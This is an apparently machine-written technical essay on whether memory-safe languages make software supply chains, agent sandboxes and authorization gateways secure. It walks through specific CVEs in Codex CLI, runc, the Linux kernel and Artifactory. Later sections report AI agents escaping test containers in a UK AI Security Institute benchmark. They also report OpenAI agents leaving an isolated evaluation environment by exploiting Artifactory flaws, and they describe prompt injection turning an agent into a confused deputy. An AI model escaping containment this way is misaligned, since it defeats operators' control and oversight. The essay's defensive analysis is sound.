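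C made the xz attack slightly more convenient. The backdoor replaced a function in another library in the same process, which safe Rust code cannot ordinarily do. But someone in Jia Tan's position on a Rust project could use an unsafe block to do the same, or have a build script steal keys without touching any other library.

### Two hundred dependencies or twenty

Suppose that the gateway has n dependencies and that attackers have a probability p of compromising each one in a given year. If the compromises are independent of each other, the probability of at least one is

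1 − (1 − p)^n.

Nobody knows the right value of p, so the table uses three assumed ones:

| Yearly chance per dependency | 200 dependencies | 20 dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 87% | 18% |

When the risk from each dependency is small, removing nine-tenths of the dependencies removes about nine-tenths of the risk. Two hundred dependencies is not extreme for Rust. Mozilla counted 406 crates for Firefox, 357 for the Rust compiler and 310 for Wasmtime, although these figures are some years old. They come from lock files, which also list crates needed only for tests or other operating systems. A count of Python packages would be too low, because many packages contain C libraries that the count would miss.

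The independence assumption is wrong in practice. The arrayref attacker compromised three crates through one account, and the LiteLLM attackers used one compromise to achieve the next. If the 200 libraries belonged to 50 people with four each, and the 0.1% applied to each person, the yearly risk would fall from 18% to 5%, but a single stolen account would affect four libraries. The number of people who can publish code into the gateway is therefore a better measure of risk than the number of packages. Cutting dependencies will also help less than the table suggests if the remaining 20 are popular, because attackers prefer popular libraries.

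How often the gateway's developers update matters even more. A bad release harms them only if they install it while it is available, and arrayref's was online for 86 minutes. A team that updates once a week, at a random time, has about a 0.9% chance of updating while a release like that is online. With 200 dependencies at 0.1% each, its yearly risk would be about 1 in 600. A team whose automatic builds fetch the latest versions every hour would be back at 18%. Updating weekly would have given very little protection against a backdoor such as xz's, which was available for weeks.

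### What the defences would have stopped

The following judgments are estimates, and assume that a project used only the defence in question:

| Defence | arrayref | LiteLLM | xz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Until the next update | Until the next update | Until the next update |
| One-week waiting period | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scan for known vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Review of every new version | Probably | Probably | Perhaps |
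| Trusted publishing | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Comparison with the source code | Perhaps | Yes | Partly |
| Few privileges, no secrets nearby | Mostly | Partly | No |

A lock file with fingerprints of each package ensures that a build uses the same code as last time, but it cannot make that code trustworthy and also holds back security fixes. PyPI warns that Python's `pip freeze` command records only names and versions, without fingerprints, so its output is not a proper lock file.

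A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore very recent releases. *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (Rust Blog, 2026) lists this among Cargo's new features in November, but developers have to turn it on themselves (InfoQ, *Rust 1.100 Ships the Never Type after Ten Years*, 2026). In *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (2026), ekse tested an early version and found that the cooldown also covers indirect dependencies, but that older versions of Cargo ignore the setting and only show a warning.

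Even a one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of arrayref and LiteLLM. *Announcing the crates.io Cooldown Proxy* says that waiting does not help against patient attackers or against malicious code that nobody ever identifies. Waiting also creates a free-rider problem. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed the machines of people who had installed it at once. If nearly everyone waited a week, discovery would depend on researchers who scan new packages and the few people who didn't wait. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the wait, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, make one by default.

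Developers can use `cargo audit` to compare their lock file with RustSec's database of advisories. According to RustSec's *cargo-audit 0.22.2*, it finds only vulnerabilities that someone has reported. It would have found nothing on the morning of the arrayref attack, but a team could use it afterwards to check whether its lock file named the compromised version. It can also examine compiled programs, but unless the developers embedded a list of dependencies, it misses about half the Rust libraries and any C code in them.

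Mozilla's `cargo vet`, which Wasmtime's developers also use, rejects a new or updated dependency unless someone at an organization the project trusts has audited that version. A reviewer who has seen the previous version needs to read only the changes. Mozilla's *How it Works* explains that the tool exempts all existing dependencies when a project adopts it, so that developers don't have to begin with hundreds of audits. As a result, the libraries a project has used longest may have been examined least.

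Rust's memory safety makes dependencies easier to review. Mozilla gives the example of a complicated text parser, which has few ways to harm the rest of the program if it contains no unsafe code and has no access to files or the network. In C, a reviewer would have to check every line for a deliberate buffer overflow. However, a determined author could still exploit known holes in Rust's borrow checker to break memory safety without using `unsafe`.

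Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* asks auditors to understand all unsafe blocks and all uses of powerful functions, such as file access, but does not ask them to check the library's entire logic. To save effort, projects can also trust a publisher instead of auditing each version, though Mozilla's *Trusting Publishers* requires an expiry date for this trust. If a project had trusted arrayref's author, the hijacked version would have counted as approved. The tool would still have stopped the update, because `proc-macro1` came from a different account. But the check normally runs when a developer submits a change, and by then the developer may already have compiled the new version and run its build script.

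Trusted publishing replaces long-lived passwords with short-lived credentials that the registry issues to a project's official release process. Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, announced it for Rust, following PyPI's example. Bieniek (2026), in *crates.io*, reports that crate owners can now also turn off ordinary publishing tokens. This combination would probably have stopped the LiteLLM attackers, who used stolen credentials, if the scanner could not reach the release step. An attacker who controls the owner's account or computer may still be able to change the settings or the source code. Jia Tan was a legitimate publisher, so trusted publishing would have confirmed the malicious xz releases as official.

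With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, so they can check that a published package matches its source. Rust crates and most of LiteLLM consist of source code, so people can often compare the files directly. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the LiteLLM incident as a case where the package didn't match its source, and LiteLLM's developers later compared 20 earlier releases with their source. Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2026) describes a new page that shows the exact files in each crate, which may differ from those in the public repository. Comparing the files doesn't help if the malicious code is in the repository too. With xz, it would have exposed the extra build step but not the purpose of the test data.

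Limiting privileges reduces the damage when every earlier defence has failed. A build machine without network access or publishing credentials would have kept the arrayref build script from downloading anything. LiteLLM's developers have started running their tests, scans and releases in separate environments. The gateway could also parse requests in a process without permission to write files, then pass the result to a second process that checks the path and writes the file. A malicious parser could misreport the agent's request, but the path check would still apply. A malicious library inside the second process could bypass that check and write files with the process's own permissions.

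Some languages go further and give a library no authority by default. The main program must pass it each permission, such as an open folder or a network connection, as an argument. WebAssembly, a format for running code in a sandbox, can separate the libraries within one program in a similar way. These designs depend on memory safety, because a library that could invent pointers might take another library's permissions. Even then, a library that needs the network could send secrets to the wrong place. Java's Security Manager once allowed different permissions for different libraries, but few programmers used it, and Java's developers have since disabled it. jsbarretto admits that some proposed changes to Rust would require "a fundamental rethink of Rust's security model".

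### Small standard libraries

Rust's standard library has no web server, JSON parser or random number generator. Programmers get these from separate crates, each of which may depend on several more. The Rust developers keep the library small partly because they promise not to break existing programs, so a poor design would stay in it permanently. Python's standard library, for example, still includes `pickle`, which developers keep using on untrusted data, as the ShadowMQ flaws demonstrated.

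After the arrayref attack, some participants in the forum discussion *Towards better dependency security* wanted a larger standard library or curated crate registries. One participant objected that if a team copied the compromised crate into its own registry, the build script would still run. Another replied that the malicious version could not have entered a curated registry, because every change would need a review. Both are right, and the benefit of a curated registry depends on whether anyone reads the updates. A private registry is also one more program to secure, and Artifactory, a common choice, has had flaws.

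The Rust developers are slowly adding features to the standard library. It now covers what the popular `lazy_static` crate was for, and crates.io displays a notice on the pages of such crates saying that visitors might not need them.

Go has an advantage for the small gateway because its standard library includes a web server, a JSON parser, logging and the `os.Root` protection against swapped links, so the gateway might need no other libraries. The gateway's developers would have to test for data races, but they would depend on one well-funded project instead of dozens of volunteers with separate accounts. A Rust version would offer a stronger guarantee about memory, but it would probably give many more strangers a way to put code into the gateway.

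## Does the language decide whether a sandbox holds?

A programming language can rule out memory corruption in one layer of a sandbox, but an agent may escape through any of several layers, often without corrupting memory. In 2025 and 2026, the layers written in Go and Rust failed mostly through logic errors and check-then-use races. The Linux kernel beneath them is written in C and has a long record of memory errors, but its most prominent flaws of 2026 are hard to classify as memory errors.

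### The layers beneath an agent

Suppose an agent writes programs and runs them in a container on a server with a GPU. The top layer is the agent tool, which controls which folders each command may change and whether the command may use the network. Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, is written in Rust.

The next layer is the container runtime, usually runc, which is written in Go. It sets up kernel restrictions on a program and then starts it. The program then sends its requests straight to the kernel. *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, a comparison by Edera, which sells a rival product, points out that all containers on a machine therefore depend on the same kernel.

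Operators can put another layer between the contained program and the host's kernel. gVisor, which is written in Go, does the work of a kernel for the contained program. It handles about 200 kinds of request and sends a much narrower range to the real kernel. A virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker instead gives the agent's programs their own kernel, and the processor keeps that kernel's memory separate from the host's. According to Edera, Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust and emulates only five devices, while the older monitor QEMU has about two million lines, much of them in C.

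The host's kernel has about 35 million lines of C, according to LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026). The GPU driver, also mostly C, runs inside the kernel with full privileges and exchanges data with the GPU's firmware. The processor and the memory chips are the bottom layer.

Each layer of a sandbox relies on all the layers below it. The runtime can request that a folder be hidden, but the kernel has to hide it. On Linux, Codex CLI now uses bubblewrap, a small C program, for part of the sandboxing, and bubblewrap also relies on the kernel. Careful Rust code in the top layer can't compensate for a kernel that allows a forbidden write. An error in the top layer is just as harmful, because the kernel enforces the rules it receives even when they are wrong.

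### A boundary that the model could move

OpenAI began moving Codex CLI from TypeScript to Rust in 2025. heise's *Security and performance* (2025) lists Rust's direct access to the operating system's sandbox functions among the reasons.

In its usual mode, the sandbox lets commands write only in the workspace, which is the folder where the user started the session, and in a few other places that the user can configure. Each command starts in a working directory, which the model chooses along with the command. There is often a good reason for the choice, such as running a project's tests from the subfolder that contains them.

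NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* explains that in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the tool could also treat the folder chosen by the model as the root of the writable area, even if that folder lay outside the workspace. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process itself had permission, though the ban on network access still held. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw and rates it 8 out of 10.

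The repository confirms that the faulty code was Rust. Bolin (2025), in *codex-linux-sandbox*, describes the fix of September 18, 2025, which concerns two functions, one in `seatbelt.rs` for macOS and one in `landlock.rs` for Linux. Each took a single folder and used it for two purposes. Simplified, the change looks like this:

```rust
// Before: one folder for both purposes
fn run(command: Command, cwd: &Path, policy: &Policy)

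// After: where the command starts, and where the boundary lies
fn run(command: Command, command_cwd: &Path,
       policy: &Policy, sandbox_cwd: &Path)
```

The first version contained nothing for the compiler to reject, since the path was valid and the program handled its memory correctly. The code lacked the rule that an agent's request must never determine the limits on that agent. Version 0.39.0 takes the boundary from the folder where the user started the session and resolves that folder's actual location before using it. Bolin also added a test that checks whether the two folders remain separate.

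The gateway between an agent and a company's files would have the same flaw if it read the name of the permitted folder from the agent's own request. Its path check could then approve every request, even if it had no race conditions. The agent wouldn't need any skill at exploiting software, and might cause damage by accident.

Separate types for the two folders would have turned any later mix-up into a compile-time error. But the original functions had only one parameter, so their programmers apparently hadn't noticed that there were two folders to distinguish. In December 2025, the Codex developers introduced a stricter type for writable folders, which accepts only absolute paths. It prevents a relative path such as `reports` from referring to different folders at different times, but a wrong absolute path still compiles.

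The distinction between the two folders caused another bug in March 2026. If a user opened a project through a symbolic link, the sandbox could try to start a command in a folder that didn't exist inside the sandbox. This time the bug made commands fail but gave the agent no extra access.

Since August 2026, Codex users have been able to change folders mid-session, so the sandbox boundary can move again. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex first checks the new folder against the session's permissions. That check now has to enforce the rule that was missing in 2025.

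### Tools that set up the container

Container runtimes need extensive privileges because they determine what a contained program can reach. They must also handle files that the container's creator partly controls, which makes them prone to the same errors as `install` and `chroot` in uutils.

In November 2025, runc's developers fixed three such flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. While preparing a container, runc covers up sensitive kernel files and writes settings to others. In all three cases, it could act on the wrong file because a link or another file had replaced the intended one, which could let a program break out of the container. The developers fixed this largely by relying on open handles, as the gateway should.

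However, handles have to stay in the right process. In CVE-2024-21626, fixed in January 2024, runc accidentally left the container with an open handle to a folder on the host. The container could use the handle to reach the host's files, even though the Go runtime had managed the handle's memory correctly.

NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, had a similarly serious flaw in 2025. The toolkit runs a helper program, written in Go, on the host while a container starts. The security company Wiz discovered that the helper inherited settings from the container that could influence which library it loaded (CVE-2025-23266). A malicious container image could therefore run its own code on the host with administrator rights. The flaw is classed as an "untrusted search path" and closely resembles the one in uutils' `chroot`. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

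Another flaw in the toolkit was a check-then-use race in a part written in C. NVIDIA's first fix, in 2024, was incomplete, so it released a second in February 2025 under CVE-2025-23359. Rewriting that part in Go would not have removed the race, since runc is written in Go and has had similar races.

A sandbox written in Rust can still have bugs in how it handles files. Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor written in Rust, comes with a helper called the jailer, which starts the monitor with as few permissions as possible. In January 2026, AWS fixed CVE-2026-1386, a bug that could make the jailer follow a link and overwrite a file elsewhere on the host. Exploiting it required an account on the host and write access to the jailer's folder, so an agent confined to the virtual machine couldn't have used it directly.

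### Where C was the problem

The best-known escape from a virtual machine is probably VENOM, from 2015. QEMU's emulated floppy disk drive accepted more data than its buffer could hold, so software inside the virtual machine could write past the end and possibly take over QEMU. Hardly anyone needed the floppy drive by then, but the code was still there. In safe Rust, a bounds check would have turned the overflow into a crash.

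The kernel has had many flaws of this sort. Edera cites CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2024-1086 as examples of why containers are a weak barrier. In the 2022 case, a subtraction went below zero and produced a huge number, so a length check passed when it should have failed, and the kernel wrote past the end of a buffer. In the 2024 case, the kernel's firewall code used an object that it had already freed. Drivers have these flaws too. In October 2025, NVIDIA fixed a use-after-free in its Linux GPU driver, CVE-2025-23280. A container that uses a GPU needs access to this driver, so the operator can't simply block it.

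agarriga (2025), in *Is memory-safe Linux within reach?*, classed 81% of the kernel vulnerabilities published so far that year as memory corruption. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer, made a very similar estimate in a talk that Slashdot quotes: about 80% of the kernel's CVEs "would be gone, just because they would be caught by Rust". The two figures don't really confirm each other, though, because Kroah-Hartman counts more than memory errors. One of his examples is a piece of Xen code that forgot to release a lock after an error. Rust usually prevents this, since a lock opens automatically when the variable that represents it goes out of scope, but forgetting to release a lock does not violate memory safety.

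The percentages also count many flaws that don't matter for containment. The kernel's maintainers issue about 13 CVEs a day, and a contained program can't reach most of the drivers involved. Memory errors may make up a larger or smaller share of the flaws it can reach.

### Were the kernel flaws of 2026 memory errors?

Within two weeks in the spring of 2026, researchers disclosed three ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator access on most Linux systems. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) came on April 29, Dirty Frag on May 7 and Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) on May 13. Dirty Frag combines two flaws, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500.

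A week after Fragnesia, Kroah-Hartman spoke at the Rust Week conference in Utrecht. Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* summarizes his view that Rust can help with the many flaws that AI now finds, and mentions these three. LinuxTeck goes further and describes the three as the type of memory-safety issue that Rust was designed to reduce, which is doubtful.

All three flaws involve the page cache, where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in memory so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. Every program that reads a file gets the same cached copy. The flaws let a user change the cached copy of a file they are only allowed to read. If the file is a program that runs with administrator rights, the change can give the user those rights. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains that the file on disk stays the same, so ordinary checksum comparisons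 miss the change.

The common cause is that the kernel treated shared data as private. Before 2017, the code behind Copy Fail read encrypted data from one set of buffers and wrote the result to another. An analysis quoted in Schaumann's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 optimization that made the code use the same buffers for both. Some of those buffers could belong to the page cache, and one decryption routine wrote four bytes into them. The fix restores separate buffers. The developers' note in NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail* says that using the same buffers had no benefit here.

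Dirty Frag and Fragnesia involve network packets, which can contain pages that other parts of the system also use. A marker on such a packet tells later code to make a private copy before changing anything. In the first half of Dirty Frag, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-43284*, one way of building packets left the marker unset, so the kernel decrypted data in place even though the packet did not own it. The other half, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43500* (2026), was in code that copied a packet only if it was a clone and overlooked other ways its data could be shared. In Fragnesia, the kernel lost the marker when it merged two buffers. NVD's *CVE-2026-43503* then reported two more functions that failed to pass it on.

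Security databases label these flaws inconsistently. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, classes CVE-2026-43500 as an out-of-bounds write. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43500* calls the same flaw a "write-what-where condition", which describes what an attacker gains rather than the programming error. For Copy Fail, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* lists an incorrect transfer of resources and a failure to check that input is consistent. Red Hat (2026) attributes Fragnesia to a "logic bug". Any count of memory errors by label therefore depends on which source supplied the labels.

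By the definition of memory safety, the three CVEs covering both parts of Dirty Frag and Fragnesia are logic errors. In each, the kernel wrote within the bounds of memory it had allocated, at the intended location, but the data there was also in use elsewhere. Copy Fail is a borderline case. *CVE-2026-31431* (gengstah, 2026) points out that the four bytes went past the end of the intended output. But they landed inside the list of pages that the routine had received as its output area, so a bounds check against that list would have passed.

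In Rust, the same behaviour could count as a memory-safety violation. Changing data while someone else holds an ordinary shared reference to it is undefined behaviour there, and safe code can't do it. A decryption function might look like this:

```rust
fn decrypt(packet: &mut Arc<[u8]>) {
    let private: &mut [u8] = Arc::make_mut(packet);
    decrypt_in_place(private);
}
```

`Arc` is Rust's type for data with several owners, and it counts them. The compiler won't let the programmer pass the shared data directly to `decrypt_in_place`, which requires exclusive access. `make_mut` provides that access, and copies the data first if it has other owners. The count replaces the kernel's marker, and `Arc` updates it automatically, so a programmer who merges two packets can't forget to carry it over.

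Preventing these flaws would be harder in a real Rust driver, because the page cache belongs to the C part of the kernel and Rust code would receive its pages through an unsafe wrapper. The wrapper's developers would have to record correctly which pages were shared, which is the information that went missing in C. The Binder driver has already shown that a justification for unsafe code can be wrong. Rust might have prevented these flaws if the driver's developers had designed its types around sharing, but translating the C code would not have been enough.

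Kroah-Hartman estimates that Rust would not catch 20% of kernel CVEs. He describes these as logic bugs, which he would prefer to spend his time on, and the flaws of that spring probably belong among them. His case for Rust still makes sense, because maintainers who no longer fix small mistakes every day have more time for the difficult ones. The benefit will take a while to arrive, though, since he wants Rust for new drivers and subsystems and intends to leave most of the existing C in place.

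Attackers have exploited logic errors. LinuxTeck reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency added Copy Fail to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, and that Microsoft had confirmed limited attacks using Dirty Frag by May 11.

### The flaws by layer

The "yes" entries in the table depend on the assumption that the replacement would have done the same work in safe code. That is plausible for a floppy drive but less so for parts of a GPU driver.

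| Layer | Language | Flaw | Weakness class | Would a memory-safe language have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tool | Rust | CVE-2025-59532 in Codex CLI | Improper input validation | No |
| GPU container toolkit | Go | CVE-2025-23266 | Untrusted search path | No |
| GPU container toolkit | C | CVE-2025-23359 | Check-then-use race | No |
| Container runtime | Go | Three flaws in runc, 2025 | Link following and races | No |
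| Helper for the virtual machine monitor | Rust | CVE-2026-1386 in Firecracker's jailer | Link following | No |
| Virtual machine monitor | Rust | CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker | Out-of-bounds write | Only in safe code |
| Virtual machine monitor | C | VENOM in QEMU | Buffer overflow | Yes |
| Kernel | C | CVE-2022-0185 | Buffer overflow | Yes |
| Kernel | C | CVE-2024-1086 | Use after free | Yes |
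| Kernel | C | Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia | Shared data treated as private | Perhaps |
| GPU driver | C | CVE-2025-23280 | Use after free | Yes |

These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so the number of rows of each kind means little.

### How many layers does an escape need?

A kernel flaw can be enough to escape from an ordinary container. Technology blogger Voss notes that containers share the page cache with the host, so a process in a container can use the kernel flaw Copy Fail to change the host's cached programs. Containers were not designed to prevent this. A virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache, so the same flaw would normally change only the copies inside the machine.

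gVisor can help in a different way, by keeping requests away from the vulnerable code. According to OffSeq's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, Fragnesia affected Google's standard container service on Ubuntu machines but not GKE Sandbox, the version that uses gVisor. A gVisor written in C could have blocked the same requests. Its developers' choice of Go matters for a different reason, which is that gVisor itself has to process whatever the agent's program sends, and a memory error there would be a new way in. It's also worth noting that the standard service was unaffected on machines with Google's own operating system, even without gVisor.

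A small calculation helps to compare the options. Suppose that in a given year an agent could find a way out through the tool's settings with a probability of 2%, through the runtime with 2%, and through the kernel with 20%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three are independent. The chance of at least one way out is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 = 23%.

| Change | Chance of a way out |
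|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Flawless tool and runtime | 20% |
| Kernel with 80% fewer flaws | 8% |
| Virtual machine whose monitor has a 2% chance of its own | 6% |

The last row assumes that a flaw in the guest's kernel helps the agent only if the agent also gets past the monitor. That is somewhat optimistic, because the host's kernel still helps run virtual machines, and a GPU inside the machine adds another connection to the hardware. Even so, virtual machines are already available, unlike a kernel written mostly in Rust.

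Edera's ranking of sandboxes doesn't follow the languages either. It gives Firecracker, written in Rust, a B+ and gVisor, written in Go, a C. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a virtual machine and gets a C+ when it uses QEMU, which is written in C. Edera's own product gets the only A, though it depends on Xen, a hypervisor also written in C. A vendor's grades for its competitors deserve little trust, and gVisor's grade looks harsh given how it fared with Fragnesia. But Edera reasonably argues for ranking sandboxes by what separates the agent from the host and how much code the agent can reach. Memory safety reduces errors in that code, and a smaller interface also helps because it exposes less code to the agent.

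### Settings that open the sandbox

Users can also turn off or weaken a working sandbox. OpenAI lets Codex users switch from the default permissions to full access, or list additional writable folders in a settings file. Adding their home folder to that list has much the same effect as CVE-2025-59532, and no update will fix it.

There are understandable reasons for such settings. When OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex on Windows, it considered Windows Sandbox, which would have isolated the agent more strongly by running it in a disposable virtual machine. OpenAI says it decided against this because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include the feature.

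Operators can make similar mistakes with containers. They may start one in privileged mode, which removes most restrictions, or give it access to the control socket of the program that manages all the containers. Kata's users may not know which monitor they are running, since QEMU is often the default. Edera cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, each escaped from standard containers about half the time, and every time when the container had a common misconfiguration. The institute had deliberately built weaknesses into the test containers, so these figures don't measure how often the models would escape a well-configured one. They do suggest that an agent will recognize an ordinary configuration mistake.

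### Leaks and errors in the hardware

Spectre, a group of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, can undermine bounds checks. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program may be able to detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses. A Rust program with a correct bounds check can therefore briefly read past the end of an array and leak the value, even though the read never happened under the language's rules.

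This can happen across the boundary of a virtual machine. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described VMScape, an attack that let a program inside a virtual machine read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process on the host. On one AMD processor, it leaked about 32 bytes per second. At that rate, copying a megabyte would take nine hours, but copying a 32-byte key takes one second once its location is known. The attack didn't depend on a memory error in QEMU, so a monitor written in Rust would need the same protection, which Linux now provides by clearing the processor's stored branch predictions. An agent can't change anything through such a leak, but it may find a password that lets it make changes.

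Memory chips can also change data without any program writing to it. In Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of a chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. A flipped bit in a pointer changes the address it points to, so the compiler's proof that the pointer was valid no longer applies. Govindavajhala and Appel demonstrated an attack of this kind on Java in 2003, using heat from a lamp to cause memory errors. Their program passed all of Java's checks, but a single flipped bit in its data gave it full control of the Java runtime with a probability of about 70%.

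GPUs have the same weakness. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU, and a single flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but operators sometimes turn it off because it reduces speed and capacity somewhat. Rowhammer and leaks like VMScape's require shared hardware, so it is easier to protect a component as small as the gateway from both by running it on a different machine from the agent.

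## Does the language decide whether authorization and monitoring work?

The language has little influence on whether authorization and monitoring work, because most of this software is already written in a memory-safe language and fails for other reasons. For example, JFrog published 44 security advisories in the first eight months of 2026 for Artifactory, its package server that runs on the Java virtual machine, and none of them describes a memory error. The language matters somewhat more for monitoring, because memory-safe programs often stop when they hit a bug, and a monitor can't detect anything while it is stopped.

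### Three requirements for authorization

Authorization works only if

- every request reaches the check, whichever route it takes;
- the check knows who is asking;
- the rule gives the right answer.

The gateway between an agent and a company's files could fail on any of these. Its programmers might add a function for renaming reports and forget to call the path check there. Two agents might log in with the same password, so the gateway couldn't apply different rules to them. A rule might let everyone in the finance group delete reports, although nobody remembers that the agent's account is in it. A check-then-use race can make even a correct decision apply to the wrong file.

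A compiler doesn't normally detect a missing permission check, since a function that renames a file without one is valid code. A formally verified rule engine doesn't help either if the request never reaches it.

### The confused deputy

Identifying who is behind a request is especially hard when one program acts on behalf of another. The operating system usually checks the permissions of the program making the request and has no information about who asked it to. A privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them is called a confused deputy.

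Norm Hardy gave the problem its name in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

The gateway could make the same mistake. Suppose it also serves the payroll team's agent, so its own account can read everything in `/work`. Its programmers then let agents attach an existing file to a report:

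```rust
fn attach(source: &Path, report: &mut ReportFile) -> io::Result<()> {
    let data = fs::read(source)?;
    report.append(&data)
}
```

The `ReportFile` type ensures that the data goes to the right folder, but nothing restricts where the data comes from. If the reporting agent asks for `/work/payroll/salaries.csv`, the operating system checks whether the gateway may read that file. The gateway has permission, so the salaries end up in a report that the agent can read.

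One fix is to check the agent's permissions for the source file, but it fails if a programmer forgets the check. A more reliable fix is to have the agent open the file and send the gateway the open handle, which Unix allows. The operating system then checks the agent's permissions when the agent opens the file, and the gateway never uses its own permissions. If `attach` accepts only an open `File` and no path, programmers are much less likely to reintroduce the mistake.

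An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. When text in an e-mail steers the agent, the resulting request reaches the gateway under the agent's name and passes every check the agent would pass. The gateway can't distinguish it from a legitimate request, so the operator has to limit what the agent may do while it works with text from strangers.

### Artifactory's advisories

Companies use Artifactory to store software packages and to fetch them from public registries, often so that other machines don't need internet access. It controls who can read or publish each package, and it may be an isolated machine's only route to the outside. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated evaluation environment reached the internet through the company's own installation of Artifactory. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that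 OpenAI's models had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory.

Artifactory is written mostly in Java. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, the July 27 version, which fixed many of these flaws, comes with OpenJDK 25, an implementation of the Java virtual machine. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* lists upgrades of Tomcat and Spring, Java components for web services. The plugins and the Ruby package code that OpenAI's report mentions use Groovy and JRuby, which also run on the Java virtual machine. JFrog doesn't always specify which part had a flaw, and other parts use Go and JavaScript, but those languages are memory-safe too.

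JFrog assigns a weakness class to each advisory. Grouped by class, the advisories dated 2026 look like this:

| Weakness class | Advisories | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization | 14 | 3 |
| Wrong authorization or privileges | 4 | 3 |
| Faulty login, or a login that outlives the account | 5 | 3 |
| Faulty check of a signature on a token or login | 3 | 3 |
| Server-side request forgery | 6 | 1 |
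| Path traversal | 4 | 1 |
| Deserialization | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 0 |

In the largest group, Artifactory answered requests without checking permissions. In CVE-2026-66380, one function listed the items attached to a container image, such as signatures, even for users who had no right to read the image. The fixed version refuses such requests. For virtual repositories, which combine several repositories under one address, it includes only the repositories that the user may read. JFrog warned that automated jobs might have relied on the missing check and would now fail.

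Flaws in identifying users were fewer but more severe. JFrog rates six of these eight as high or critical, compared with three of the 14 missing checks, probably because anyone who can pass for an administrator gains all of an administrator's rights. Artifactory identifies users by tokens, which are data signed by the server. In CVE-2026-65616, it did not properly verify the signature when renewing a token, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token. In CVE-2026-42016, it verified the signature and the issuer but not what the token permitted. The only critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, could under the default configuration give administrator rights to someone who had not logged in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers have exploited it.

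Wrong rules also appear among the ordinary bugs in the release notes. In one bug, a particular combination of groups, projects and stages let users delete packages they should only have been able to read, though each setting may well have looked reasonable by itself.

Server-side request forgery is a form of confused deputy. A user supplies an address, and the server fetches it from its own position in the network, which may let it reach internal services that the user can't. Artifactory is prone to this because it is designed to fetch software for other machines. When handling packages for Terraform, a tool for configuring cloud services, it could contact any address and return the response. The fixed version refuses external addresses unless an administrator has allowed them. The count of six may also be too low, because JFrog classes CVE-2026-68753 as missing authorization, even though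 it let anonymous users reach restricted content through a repository for which Artifactory held its own credentials.

### The eight flaws credited to OpenAI

The July 27 release notes list nine CVEs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight credited to OpenAI staff, and ToolsLib (2026) reports the same number from BleepingComputer. Rescana names seven of them, and an Ars Technica article reposted by fast-feed adds the eighth:

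| CVE | Weakness class |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65923, CVE-2026-65924, CVE-2026-65925 | Server-side request forgery |
| CVE-2026-65921 | Path traversal |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Deserialization |
| CVE-2026-66014 | Faulty authentication |
| CVE-2026-66015 | Wrong privileges |
| CVE-2026-66018 | Exposure of sensitive information |

JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the official record for the path traversal flaw, names an OpenAI employee as the person who found it. The agents found more than these eight. OpenAI's report also credits them with finding CVE-2026-66384, another path traversal flaw, which JFrog fixed in August.

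The agents were capable attackers with a strong incentive to get out, and the flaws credited to OpenAI are all of types that a memory-safe language permits. The agents probably had to rely on such flaws because the Java server had few memory errors to find, which is an argument for Java. The same server in C might have had all of these flaws and memory errors as well.

### How much the tally can show

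Of the 44 advisories, 43 appeared between July 27 and August 28. JFrog's list has eight from 2024 and none from 2025, so the number of advisories evidently depends on how hard people search for flaws. It will also grow, since JFrog fixed several more high-severity flaws in October and is withholding the details until more customers upgrade.

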